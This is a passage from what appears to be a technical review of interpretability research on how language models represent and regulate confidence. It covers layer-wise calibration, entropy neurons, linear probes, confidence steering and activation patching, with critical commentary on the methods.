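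Joshi and colleagues computed similar directions for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but adding them gave no consistent improvement. All four models show the phase, but they found a direction that reproduces it only in Phi-2. The phase is clearest on knowledge questions. On tests of grammar, everyday cause and effect, and sentiment, Phi-2's accuracy climbs gradually until about layer 28, so there is no stretch of layers where calibration changes but accuracy does not. All the tasks had single-token answers.

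The experiment is also partly circular, because $\hat{c}$ is the average of what the last three layers add. Using it at layer 25 applies that average update early, so if the last layers improve calibration, it is not surprising that $\hat{c}$ does too. The result does suggest that part of the late update is similar across questions, because one fixed vector helped on several datasets. It does not identify the components that write this vector or show that Phi-2 has a direction reserved for confidence. The method is also not entirely clear, because an appendix says the direction came from linear probes, while the main text gives the formula above.

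### Languages in which the final layer does worse

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested eight model families on MMLU, in the original English and in translations into 14 languages, and on Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties. In English, the calibration of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved steadily through to the final layer. In most other languages, it peaked somewhat earlier and then worsened. The well-calibrated layers began at layer 24 of 32 in Llama and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere. The same pattern appeared in all eight families and in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B.

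At Llama's final layer, ECE was 0.046 in English and averaged 0.231 in the other languages. Zhou and colleagues used one set of questions to pick the single layer with the lowest average error, then tested it on new questions:

| Model | Layer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Final | 0.224 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3 | Best single layer | 0.143 | 0.714 |
| Aya | Final | 0.244 | 0.683 |
| Aya | Best single layer | 0.176 | 0.667 |

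In Llama, the chosen layer also separated right answers from wrong ones better, so the final layers had lost some useful information about correctness. In Aya, the chosen layer improved only the level of confidence and separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well.

Part of the disagreement with Joshi and colleagues could come from the different measures. Joshi and colleagues take the probability each layer gives its own answer and check whether that answer is right. Zhou and colleagues take the probability an earlier layer gives the model's final answer and check whether the final answer is right. If a layer gives C a probability of 0.8 and B 0.1, and the model finally answers B, Joshi and colleagues would record a confidence of 0.8 in C, while Zhou and colleagues would record 0.1 in B. Zhou and colleagues chose their measure because users see only the final answer and need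 to know how reliable it is.

The published formulas also differ in that Joshi and colleagues normalize the intermediate vector before unembedding it, while the formula in *Beyond the Final Layer* has no normalization step. If the code follows that formula, the vector's length affects the confidence read from intermediate layers.

The choice of measure clearly matters in some cases. In English, Joshi and colleagues found that calibration error rose around layer 28 of Llama-3-8B, while Zhou and colleagues found only steady improvement in a closely related model. Their prompts differed too, with Zhou and colleagues putting eight worked examples before each question and Joshi and colleagues none. On MGSM, a multilingual set of maths problems, Llama's best layer for English was layer 29 when confidence was measured as the gap between the top two tokens' probabilities, but the final layer when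 it was measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens.

Different measures cannot fully explain the disagreement, however, because Zhou and colleagues scored every language in the same way and still found a difference between English and the rest. Both studies find that calibration on English improves over the last few layers. Their main results differ mostly because Joshi and colleagues tested only English. Neither study finds the best calibration in the middle layers. Zhou and colleagues' "late-intermediate" layers start at a relative depth of 0.75, or about 0.9 for Western European languages in the 70B model.

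The reason language matters is less clear. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on mostly English data adapts the final layers to English output at the expense of other languages. The size of the gap between languages gives this explanation some support. Non-English ECE exceeded English ECE by 0.185 in Llama 3, by 0.055 in Qwen2.5, whose training data covered 29 languages, and by 0.016 in Qwen3, whose training data covered 119. Aya fits the explanation less well, because it was trained for many languages and its final layer is still worse calibrated than earlier ones.

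The two models also err in different directions. Outside English, Llama 3 is underconfident on average, with 34.5% confidence and 41.2% accuracy. Aya is overconfident on average, with 76.9% confidence and 48.8% accuracy over all languages. If the last layers removed too much confidence, that might explain Llama's underconfidence but not Aya's overconfidence. Llama must still be overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, because its ECE of 23 points is much larger than the 7-point gap between its average confidence and its accuracy.

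The largest layer effects in the study need some caution. For Bengali maths problems, one confidence score had an ECE of 0.66 at Llama's final layer and 0.016 at layer 23. But Llama solved only 18% of these problems, and a layer that assigns low confidence to everything will look well calibrated when most answers are wrong. Zhou and colleagues also picked layer 23 because it did best on these same problems. When they chose one layer in advance and tested it on new problems, average ECE outside English fell from 0.384 to 0.251. On MKQA, a set of open factual questions, the same procedure reduced it only from 0.257 to 0.240, and ECE in English worsened from 0.155 to 0.250.

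Combining layers can work better than choosing one. Zhou and colleagues averaged the predictions of every layer that beat the final one in a given language, which cut Llama's ECE on the translated MMLU to 0.060. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, applied a similar idea to stated confidence. They asked models to rate their answers from 0 to 9, averaged the logits for the rating over several late layers, and used the expected rating instead of the most likely one. For Llama3 8B on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.017, against 0.155 for the best alternative they tested. AUROC was 0.615, against 0.606 for the best alternative, so the gain was almost entirely in the level of confidence.

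### How a neuron can lower confidence without changing the answer

The lens shows at what depth confidence changes but not which components change it. The best-understood candidates are entropy neurons, a small group in the last layer's MLP. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) introduced the name after finding that artificially raising their activation made the output distribution more spread out. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how the neurons produce this effect.

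Entropy neurons have large output weights, which weight decay penalizes, so they presumably do something useful. But multiplying those weights by the unembedding matrix gives almost the same small change for every token, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Stolfo and colleagues explained this using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions and shows how strongly it stretches each one. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix has 768 such directions and shrinks roughly the last dozen almost to zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these last directions, which form the matrix's near-null space.

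What they write still makes the residual stream longer, and the final normalization divides by a measure of that length. Split the final vector into a part $r$ that the unembedding matrix can read and a perpendicular part $n$ in the near-null space. Leaving out the normalization's learned weights and the subtraction of the mean, a vector with $d$ entries gives

$$\text{logits} \approx \sqrt{d}\;\frac{r\,W_U}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2}}.$$

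Increasing $n$ enlarges the denominator but not the numerator, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. If $n$ starts at zero, it has to grow to $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.7) times the length of $r$ to halve the logits. Conversely, a neuron that cancels part of an existing $n$ shortens the vector and makes the model more confident. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found a neuron that reduced both the normalization's divisor and the entropy.

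A small example shows what halving does. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and has only three tokens to choose from, with logits of 4, 2 and 0. The probability of Canberra is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^2 + e^0} = \frac{54.6}{63.0} = 0.867.$$

With the logits halved, it becomes

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} = \frac{7.39}{11.11} = 0.665.$$

| Token | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | New probability |
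|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.867 | 2 | 0.665 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.117 | 1 | 0.245 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.090 |

Canberra stays first, Sydney second and Melbourne third, so a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer. The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 (using natural logarithms). Whether this improves calibration depends on how often the model is right in such cases. A probability of 0.665 is close to ideal if the model is right two-thirds of the time, but if it is right 87% of the time, the halving has made it underconfident.

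Temperature scaling does much the same thing from outside the model by dividing all logits by one fixed number. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on the translated MMLU, it cut Aya's ECE from 0.244 to 0.154 but slightly raised Llama 3's, from 0.224 to 0.234. They attribute the failure to differences between languages that a single number cannot handle. Entropy neurons are more flexible because their activation, and therefore the divisor, can change from one token to the next.

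### Evidence for entropy neurons

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss (how badly it predicts the actual next token) changed. They then repeated the test while holding the normalization's divisor at its original value. The share of the effect that disappeared in the second run is due to normalization. The two runs differed little for randomly chosen neurons. For entropy neurons, the share was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

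Training choices may explain some of this variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The version with dropout had a more pronounced near-null space, which would make it easier for entropy neurons to adjust confidence.

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right, because it takes some probability away from the correct token, but it prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model incorrectly assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

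The same neuron responds to repetition. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model 100 tokens of text twice in a row, which makes the second half easy to predict. When they kept the neuron's activation at or below its first-half average, the entropy of the model's predictions in the second half fell by up to 70%. So the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence while the model is copying.

The signal that activates this neuron comes largely from induction heads in much earlier layers. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that the same continuation will follow. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the three strongest are in layers 5 and 6. Disabling one of them in layer 5 greatly reduced the neuron's activation, and disabling the other two as well reduced it further. The last layer therefore changes the probabilities using information that the model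 computed around its middle layers. Stolfo and colleagues examined only last-layer neurons, so their results don't show whether earlier layers contain similar ones.

Joshi and colleagues tested whether the near-null space matters for calibration by removing the weakest 5%, 10% and 15% of directions from Phi-2's unembedding matrix. Accuracy hardly changed and ECE fluctuated only slightly, which they took as a sign that these directions contribute little. But entropy neurons act through the normalization, which comes before the unembedding. Removing directions from the matrix doesn't change the length of the vector being normalized, so the neurons still have their effect. Holding the normalization's divisor fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did in the same model, is a better test.

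Joshi and colleagues found that the calibration direction, $\hat{c}$, is spread over many directions of the unembedding matrix and not concentrated in the near-null space, so it seems to be a different mechanism. However, adding almost any unrelated vector makes the residual stream longer, which alone would tend to shrink the logits and reduce ECE in an overconfident model. Comparing $\hat{c}$ with random vectors of the same length would help show whether it has a special role.

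### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also described token-frequency neurons, which regulate confidence more directly. These neurons move the output towards or away from the token frequencies of the training text by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Predicting each token in proportion to its frequency is a sensible fallback when a model is highly uncertain about the next token, and in Pythia 410M, high-entropy predictions tended to be closer to these frequencies.

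This changes common and rare tokens by different amounts, so unlike uniform shrinking, it can alter their ranking. The example that Stolfo and colleagues studied most closely unexpectedly suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the output closer to the true frequencies, apparently because the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than they occur.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

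The clearest confirmation came from models without normalization. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the variable divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant, one normalization step at a time, and fine-tuned the models to adjust. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss of the original model but had no effect on the version without normalization, as the mechanism predicts.

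The altered model was also more confident. Its average entropy dropped from 2.86 to 2.53, and its ECE rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first ECE as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think the increase in overconfidence is too large to come from the disabled neurons alone. The attention and MLP parts also received unnormalized inputs, which may have harmed calibration in other ways.

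Newer work extends the evidence beyond the original models. *INTRYGUE* (2026), a study of uncertainty in systems that answer from retrieved documents, ablated 30 entropy neurons in each of three models. This lowered entropy on a conversational question-answering test, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer changed almost nothing. The experiments also support the link between induction heads and entropy neurons.

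*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied the near-null space with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many learned features. Some features in that space shifted the output entropy far more than random ones did, apparently through normalization. Others had a negligible effect, so a feature that writes into the near-null space does not necessarily control confidence.

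Entropy neurons sometimes affect a model's answer as well as its confidence. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models false statements followed by a prompt to repeat them, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model could copy the context, answer from what it had learned in training, or say something else. Ablating 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 switched 2.5% of the "something else" answers to copying, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. It switched only 0.4% of the answers from learned knowledge to copying, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Shifts towards copying reached 6.2% in Llama-3-8B.

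These effects are small, but shrinking all logits equally could not produce them. Tighidet and colleagues always took the most likely token, and equal shrinking doesn't change which token that is, so the neurons must also have some direct influence on particular logits. The results differed less from those of random ablations in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B than in the other models.

Tighidet and colleagues also revised the definition of entropy neurons, which earlier work had identified partly by their unusually large output weights. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that wrote most strongly into the near-null space had smaller weights than other neurons, so a search for large weights would miss them.

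Entropy neurons may not explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified the ten strongest entropy neurons in base models and in their post-trained versions, and found that the two sets overlapped heavily and had very similar weights. The paper concludes that these neurons cannot account for the difference in confidence. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the comparison relied on weights and not on activity. Further training could leave a neuron's output weights unchanged but alter earlier layers so that the neuron becomes active on different tokens.

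## Linear probes for correctness and stated confidence

The logit lens converts a layer's activations into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary, which makes it useful for studying next-token confidence. It is less useful for stated confidence, because a model still processing a question is not about to output a rating, and for the correctness signal, because no token stands for "this answer will be right". Researchers therefore train linear probes to predict both from the activations. These probes often work well from the middle layers onward, but a successful probe is only weak evidence that the model uses the information.

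### How a layer-by-layer probe study works

The researchers first choose a token position, such as the last token of the question or of the answer. They run the model on a few thousand questions, save the residual stream at that position after every layer, and record the quantity they want to predict. For a numerical target such as stated confidence, the usual probe is ridge regression. Given the vector $h_i$ and the target $y_i$ for each question $i$, it finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

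$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures the errors, and the second penalizes large weights. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries, so without the penalty a probe could fit 3,000 training questions perfectly even if the targets were random numbers. For a yes-or-no target such as correctness, researchers use logistic regression with a similar penalty.

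Researchers fit one probe per layer, test each on questions not used to train it, and plot the scores against depth. Kumaran and colleagues used this method on Gemma 3 27B with 3,000 trivia questions.

Picking the best layer after seeing the scores can overstate the result, since the highest of 32 noisy scores is partly luck. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, reports the highest score across layers without testing the chosen layer on further data. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares layers using more than one way of combining tokens, which produces more scores and makes a high score by luck more likely. Choosing the layer on a separate validation set avoids this problem.

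A more serious problem for correctness probes is that they can predict errors by recognizing hard questions, without any information about the particular answer. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for this. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) made this comparison using activations from about 15% of the way through the model's reasoning, and the probes' AUROC dropped sharply. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that early in the reasoning, activations added little to a predictor that already included question difficulty. However, the activations could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, so they carried some information beyond difficulty.

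### Accuracy and stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B

Miao and Ungar trained probes for correctness and stated confidence in the same models and compared them. Their most detailed results come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been trained as a chat assistant.

The accuracy probe used the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that contained only an instruction to solve a problem. Its target was empirical accuracy, the share of 50 sampled solutions that were right. At layer 21 of 28, the probe's output correlated with empirical accuracy at r = 0.80, and the best R-squared on test questions at any layer was 0.55. The stated-confidence probe used a different prompt, which instructed the model to rate its chance of solving the problem without solving it. Test R-squared for this probe reached 0.85, and high and low ratings separated most clearly in the later layers.

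Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has well-calibrated information about its own accuracy but fails to express it. However, their accuracy probe is applied to the prompt before the model has written any of its solution, so it can predict success only from the question. A probe that had learned to recognize hard maths problems might do just as well. They do not report a baseline using only the text of the question, which would help to distinguish information about the model's own accuracy from information about the problem's difficulty.

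Miao and Ungar then compared the two probes' weights. The cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer, which they take as evidence that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence along separate, nearly perpendicular directions.

### What a cosine near zero can show

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For Qwen2.5-7B the standard deviation is 0.017, so about 98% of random pairs would have a cosine within 0.04 of zero. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) plots how the range of cosines narrows as the number of dimensions grows.

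So the measured cosine is what two unrelated probes would give. Unfortunately, two closely related probes can give it too. What matters for their predictions is how the activations vary, which the ordinary cosine ignores. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the predictions of probes A and B is

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

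Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 20 along one direction and 1 along every other. Both probes put a weight of 1 on the main direction. Each also has a weight vector of length 5 along minor directions, perpendicular to the other probe's. Then

$$\text{cosine} = \frac{1}{1+25} = 0.04, \qquad \text{correlation} = \frac{400}{400+25} = 0.94.$$

By their weights the probes look unrelated, yet they make almost the same predictions.

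Real activations are uneven in this way. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B, where the activations effectively varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. The formula above accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes trained on one kind of statement worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues also found five mutually perpendicular directions that each separated true from false statements across all their datasets, so perpendicular directions can carry the same kind of information.

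A theoretical objection is that the angle between two probes need not match the angle between the directions in which the model writes the two signals. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction in which a model represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that best reads it, unless both vectors have lengths close to 1.

Other studies draw the same inference from small cosines. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) calls six probes structurally independent because their cosines average below 0.06. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.007 between a probe for the model's verdict on its answer and one for how reliably it can retrieve the fact. The same paper has a better test of whether the verdict probe adds information, which doesn't depend on the angle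 between the probes. It added the verdict probe's output to a regression that already included retrieval reliability, stated confidence, the verdict itself and token probability. This raised the AUROC for predicting a changed answer from 0.919 to 0.958.

Miao and Ungar anticipated part of the objection. For both accuracy and confidence, they found ten directions that together held essentially all the linearly readable information about that quantity. The confidence probe kept 96–99% of its R-squared when they removed the accuracy directions from the activations, and the accuracy probe kept 72–96% when they removed the confidence directions. The strongest correlation between the two sets of directions was 0.40 at one layer and 0.23 to 0.36 at most others.

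These results are much better evidence than the cosine. Most of what the confidence probe detects seems unrelated to accuracy. But a correlation of up to 0.40 and a loss of up to 28% mean that the two signals overlap somewhat, so "orthogonal" is too strong.

### The reversal when one prompt asks for both

Miao and Ungar also computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activation for low-confidence questions from the average for high-confidence ones, and did the same for accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between these two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21, compared with less than 0.04 for the ridge weights at the same layer. The measured similarity therefore depends on how the directions are computed. A difference in averages includes everything that distinguishes the two groups of questions, while ridge regression can discount whatever doesn't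 help its prediction.

When the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in a single prompt, the cosine was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect. They suggest that hard problems produce strong activations related to effort, which the model then treats as a sign of confidence.

The name fits the experiment poorly. The joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and Miao and Ungar say they used activations from the last prompt token throughout, when the model had written neither. Any contamination must therefore come from the instructions or from preparation for the task. The reversal might also have a simpler cause. If the joint prompt led the model to give higher ratings to problems it usually gets wrong, that alone would make the two averages point in opposite directions. Comparing the ratings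 with accuracy under each prompt would test this.

### Steering the stated confidence

Miao and Ungar also tested whether steering could change the ratings. They gave the model each question under 11 versions of the confidence prompt, including one telling it to assume that it was probably wrong. For each question they subtracted the average activation behind ratings below 25% from the average behind ratings above 75%, and then averaged these differences over questions. During generation they added the resulting direction to the residual stream at one layer, which they had chosen on validation questions:

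$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the steering direction, $\bar n$ is the average length of the residual stream at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The average confidence that the base models stated on MATH, a set of competition problems, changed as follows:

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | α = −0.75 | α = 0 | α = +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
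| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 of 28 | 0.75 | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 of 32 | 0.75 | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 27 of 32 | 0.84 | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |

Directions computed on MATH also worked on other datasets, though unevenly. On trivia questions, they moved Llama's average rating between 6.0% and 76.5%, but Qwen's only between 52.7% and 64.3%. Directions from the base models also shifted the chat versions' ratings.

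These are large interventions, since a strength of 0.75 adds a vector three-quarters as long as the stream. Still, the ratings changed fairly smoothly in both directions, which would be surprising if the steering were merely damaging the model. The steering direction may partly encode an instruction to be cautious, because the prompt wording differs between the high and low ratings. Comparing activations within each question removes the effect of difficulty but not this difference in wording. The table shows the layers that worked best, so the results do not rule out an influence from earlier layers.

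Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question, so that the model's stated confidence would match the probe's estimate of accuracy. On MATH, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. This makes the ratings far more useful, but the researchers' procedure supplied the link between accuracy and stated confidence, so the improvement does not show that the models could make that link on their own.

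### Doubt expressed in words

Models more often convey confidence to people through phrasing than through a percentage. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied hedges such as "I'm not sure, but". They used a larger model to score how decisive each answer sounded. They then compared the questions that drew the most hedging with those that drew the least, computing the difference in average activations at the last question token in every layer of three chat models with 7–8 billion parameters.

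The two groups formed separate clusters from the middle layers onward. The directions computed from three different question sets became alike at similar depths. Using only the most and least hedged questions makes the separation look cleaner than it would be for typical questions.

Ji and colleagues compared hedging with semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. The correlation averaged about 0.3 in each model. In Llama, it was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, which asks about facts from Wikidata. Hedging is therefore a poor guide to how much these models' answers vary.

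Adding the hedging direction made all three models sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. Ji and colleagues then added it only where the model's answers varied more than its wording suggested, to reduce confident wrong answers. They also tried random vectors of the same strength, a control that many steering studies lack. The table gives the share of confident wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B:

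| Dataset | No steering | Random vector | Hedging direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

On TriviaQA, random vectors produced about three-quarters of the reduction. The hedging direction did clearly better on the other two datasets, so it has a specific effect, but part of the benefit came from disturbing the model at all. Refusals also rose from 19.1% to 27.9% on average. Ji and colleagues steered with a separate direction for each layer, so the experiment does not show which depth matters.

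### Probes before and after the answer

A probe that reads the finished answer should predict correctness better than one that reads only the question, if the question-only probe mostly detects difficulty. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two in five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. One probe read the last token of a prompt about how likely the model was to succeed, and the other read the last token of a prompt about whether the answer the model had just given was right.

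Kale also trained a third probe, which reads the activations from before the answer but learns to reproduce the second probe's estimates instead of the right-or-wrong labels. Average AUROC was:

| Questions | Before the answer | Before the answer, trained on later estimates | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

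The third probe closes between half and three-quarters of the gap, although it gets no input that the first one lacks. The first probe must have missed information that was already in the earlier activations, perhaps because a single right or wrong answer is a noisier target than a graded estimate. A probe's score is therefore a lower limit on what is readable at a layer, and a dip in the curve may reflect the probe's training data as much as the model.

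Calibration was usually best around layers 16–24 and often got worse in the final layers. That range is rough because Kale tested only every eighth layer and averaged results by layer number across models with different numbers of layers. Layer 24 is 75% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B but 38% of the way through the 64-layer Qwen3-32B. The result therefore supports little more than a peak somewhere before the final layers.

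### A correctness probe that works across languages

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, also found the most useful correctness signal in the middle layers. Their probe reads a weighted average of all layers,

$$\bar h = \sum_{l} \alpha_l h_l, \qquad \sum_l \alpha_l = 1,$$

and learns the layer weights $\alpha_l$ during training. They trained it on answers in French and tested it on five other languages without further training. For Qwen3 8B on a set of open factual questions, AUROC was 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.80 in Russian, 0.73 in Polish, 0.70 in English and 0.64 in Japanese. Reading the last token of the answer gave better rankings than reading the last token of the question, as in Kale's comparison.

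Kyriakou and colleagues tested which layers mattered by removing three neighbouring layers at a time from the average. Removing middle layers reduced the probe's performance most. Removing later layers sometimes improved it in the new languages, probably because the probe had learned French-specific features from those layers. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the last layers worsen calibration outside English.

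The layer weights are less informative, because a probe that weighted all layers equally did about as well. Neighbouring layers share so much of the residual stream that a probe can recover the same signal from many combinations of layers. The equal-weight probe was still most sensitive to the same layers, so the middle-layer peak does not seem to be an accident of training. Kyriakou and colleagues describe these tests as causal, but they removed layers only from the probe's input and ran the language model unchanged. The tests therefore show which layers this probe relies on, and they can't show where the model gets its own information.

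### Scores that use change across layers

Other methods measure how activations change with depth. In *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026) applied the softmax function to each layer's activation vector and measured the KL divergence between every pair of layers. For a 32-layer model, this gives a 32 × 32 map of how much the layers differ. They then trained a classifier based on decision trees to predict correctness from the map.

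When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the maps' average precision at detecting errors was 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points lower than an ordinary probe's. On datasets the classifier had not seen, it was 1.0 to 2.9 points higher, and the maps also gave more accurate probabilities. Patterns of change between layers may therefore be less tied to a particular kind of question than the activations themselves. However, the maps were used with a more flexible classifier than the linear probe, which may explain some of the difference.

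Similar methods track different quantities across layers. *TRACE* (2026) uses the logit lens to score each candidate answer at every layer and treats the scores as one trajectory. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) tracks what each layer's MLP adds at the final prompt token. An older method, Chain-of-Embeddings, assumed that when an answer is correct, the hidden state moves further between layers and changes direction less. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this pattern varies between models, so a fixed rule can fail where a trained classifier would adapt.

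These methods provide modest evidence that no single layer contains the whole signal. Within one dataset, a probe on one layer's activations did about as well as a method using a map of activations from all layers. Combining layers helps mainly with transfer to new data.

### Information the model may not use

To test whether a model uses the directions that truth probes find, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along several of them at layer 15. Directions specific to one kind of statement increased the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones by an average of 0.05 in log-probability. The general direction, which came from all the datasets together, reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, but the general direction did not make the model more truthful, even though it detects truth broadly. One explanation Ying and colleagues offer is that the general direction is a mixture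 of the specific ones, and that only the specific directions affect the output.

Probes can also favour the wrong directions for a purely statistical reason, which *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyses for regression without a penalty. Take the principal directions of the activations, along which their coordinates are uncorrelated. The weight that such a probe gives to direction $v$ is

$$\frac{\text{cov}(z_v, y)}{\sigma_v^2},$$

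where $z_v$ is the activation's coordinate along $v$, $\sigma_v^2$ is its variance and $y$ is the target. Dividing by the variance gives large weights to directions along which the activations hardly vary, even if their link to the target is weak. Pushing the model along such a direction can take it far outside its normal range without changing the behaviour in question.

The ridge penalty reduces these weights by adding a constant to the denominator. But Miao and Ungar, like most researchers, chose the penalty size that gave the best predictions, and that size does not necessarily give the direction the model uses. They steered along the confidence direction but not the accuracy direction, so it is unknown whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the accuracy information.

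## Patching experiments that trace stated confidence through Gemma 3

Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B at chosen layers and token positions and measured the effect on its confidence ratings, to find out when a model computes its stated confidence and which activations the rating depends on. They found that the signal behind a rating is present before the middle of the network, at a token just after the answer. Several layers later, it reaches the position where the model writes the rating.

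### Confidence computed on demand or stored with the answer

A model could produce a confidence rating in two ways. On the just-in-time account, it computes its confidence only when asked, by attending to the question and the answer. On the cached retrieval account, it evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result in the residual stream at a nearby token, and retrieves it if asked for a rating.

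To tell these apart, the researchers needed a token that comes after the answer but before any mention of confidence. Take the question "What is the name for a hare's nest?", to which the right answer is "form". Their prompt contains, in order:

1. a sentence introducing a question and an answer the model gave earlier;
2. the question and the answer, "form";
3. a newline;
4. instructions to rate the answer by choosing one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0);
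5. the word "Confidence" and a colon, after which the model writes its choice.

Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the residual stream at the newline cannot depend on the instructions that follow it. Any confidence signal there must have formed without a request for a rating. At the final colon, the model has processed the whole prompt and has to produce the rating.

Kumaran and colleagues scored each rating by the midpoint of its class, such as 0.85 for the class covering 0.8–0.9. Every class began with a different token, so they could also count how often an intervention changed the rating's first token. Without intervention, Gemma answered 77.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. Its ratings were reasonably informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

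For these runs, the researchers gave Gemma a prompt containing an answer it had written earlier. They argue that this makes no difference, because a transformer's activations depend only on the preceding text. But that holds only if all the preceding text is the same as when Gemma wrote the answer, and the prompt's opening sentence presents the answer as finished, which might lead Gemma to evaluate it. The experiments therefore show that Gemma can compute a confidence signal before anyone asks for a rating, but they don't quite show that it does so whenever it answers a question.

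### Steering at the newline and the colon

The researchers built a steering direction for each layer and position by subtracting the average activation for 25 answers rated "No chance" from the average for 25 rated "Almost certain". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled it to 3% of the residual stream's length and then multiplied it by 2 or 5. The stronger version was 15% of the stream's length, compared with 75% in Miao and Ungar's work.

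They then steered the model on 200 other questions, half with high original ratings and half with low ones. Adding the direction raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them. The effect peaked at layers 21–25 at the newline and layers 30–35 at the final colon. Steering had no effect at the token right after the newline or at a different colon within the instructions.

Steering also worked at the last token of the answer, but that result is harder to interpret because changing this token's vector may change which answer the later layers appear to be rating. The researchers concentrated on the newline because it is not part of the answer.

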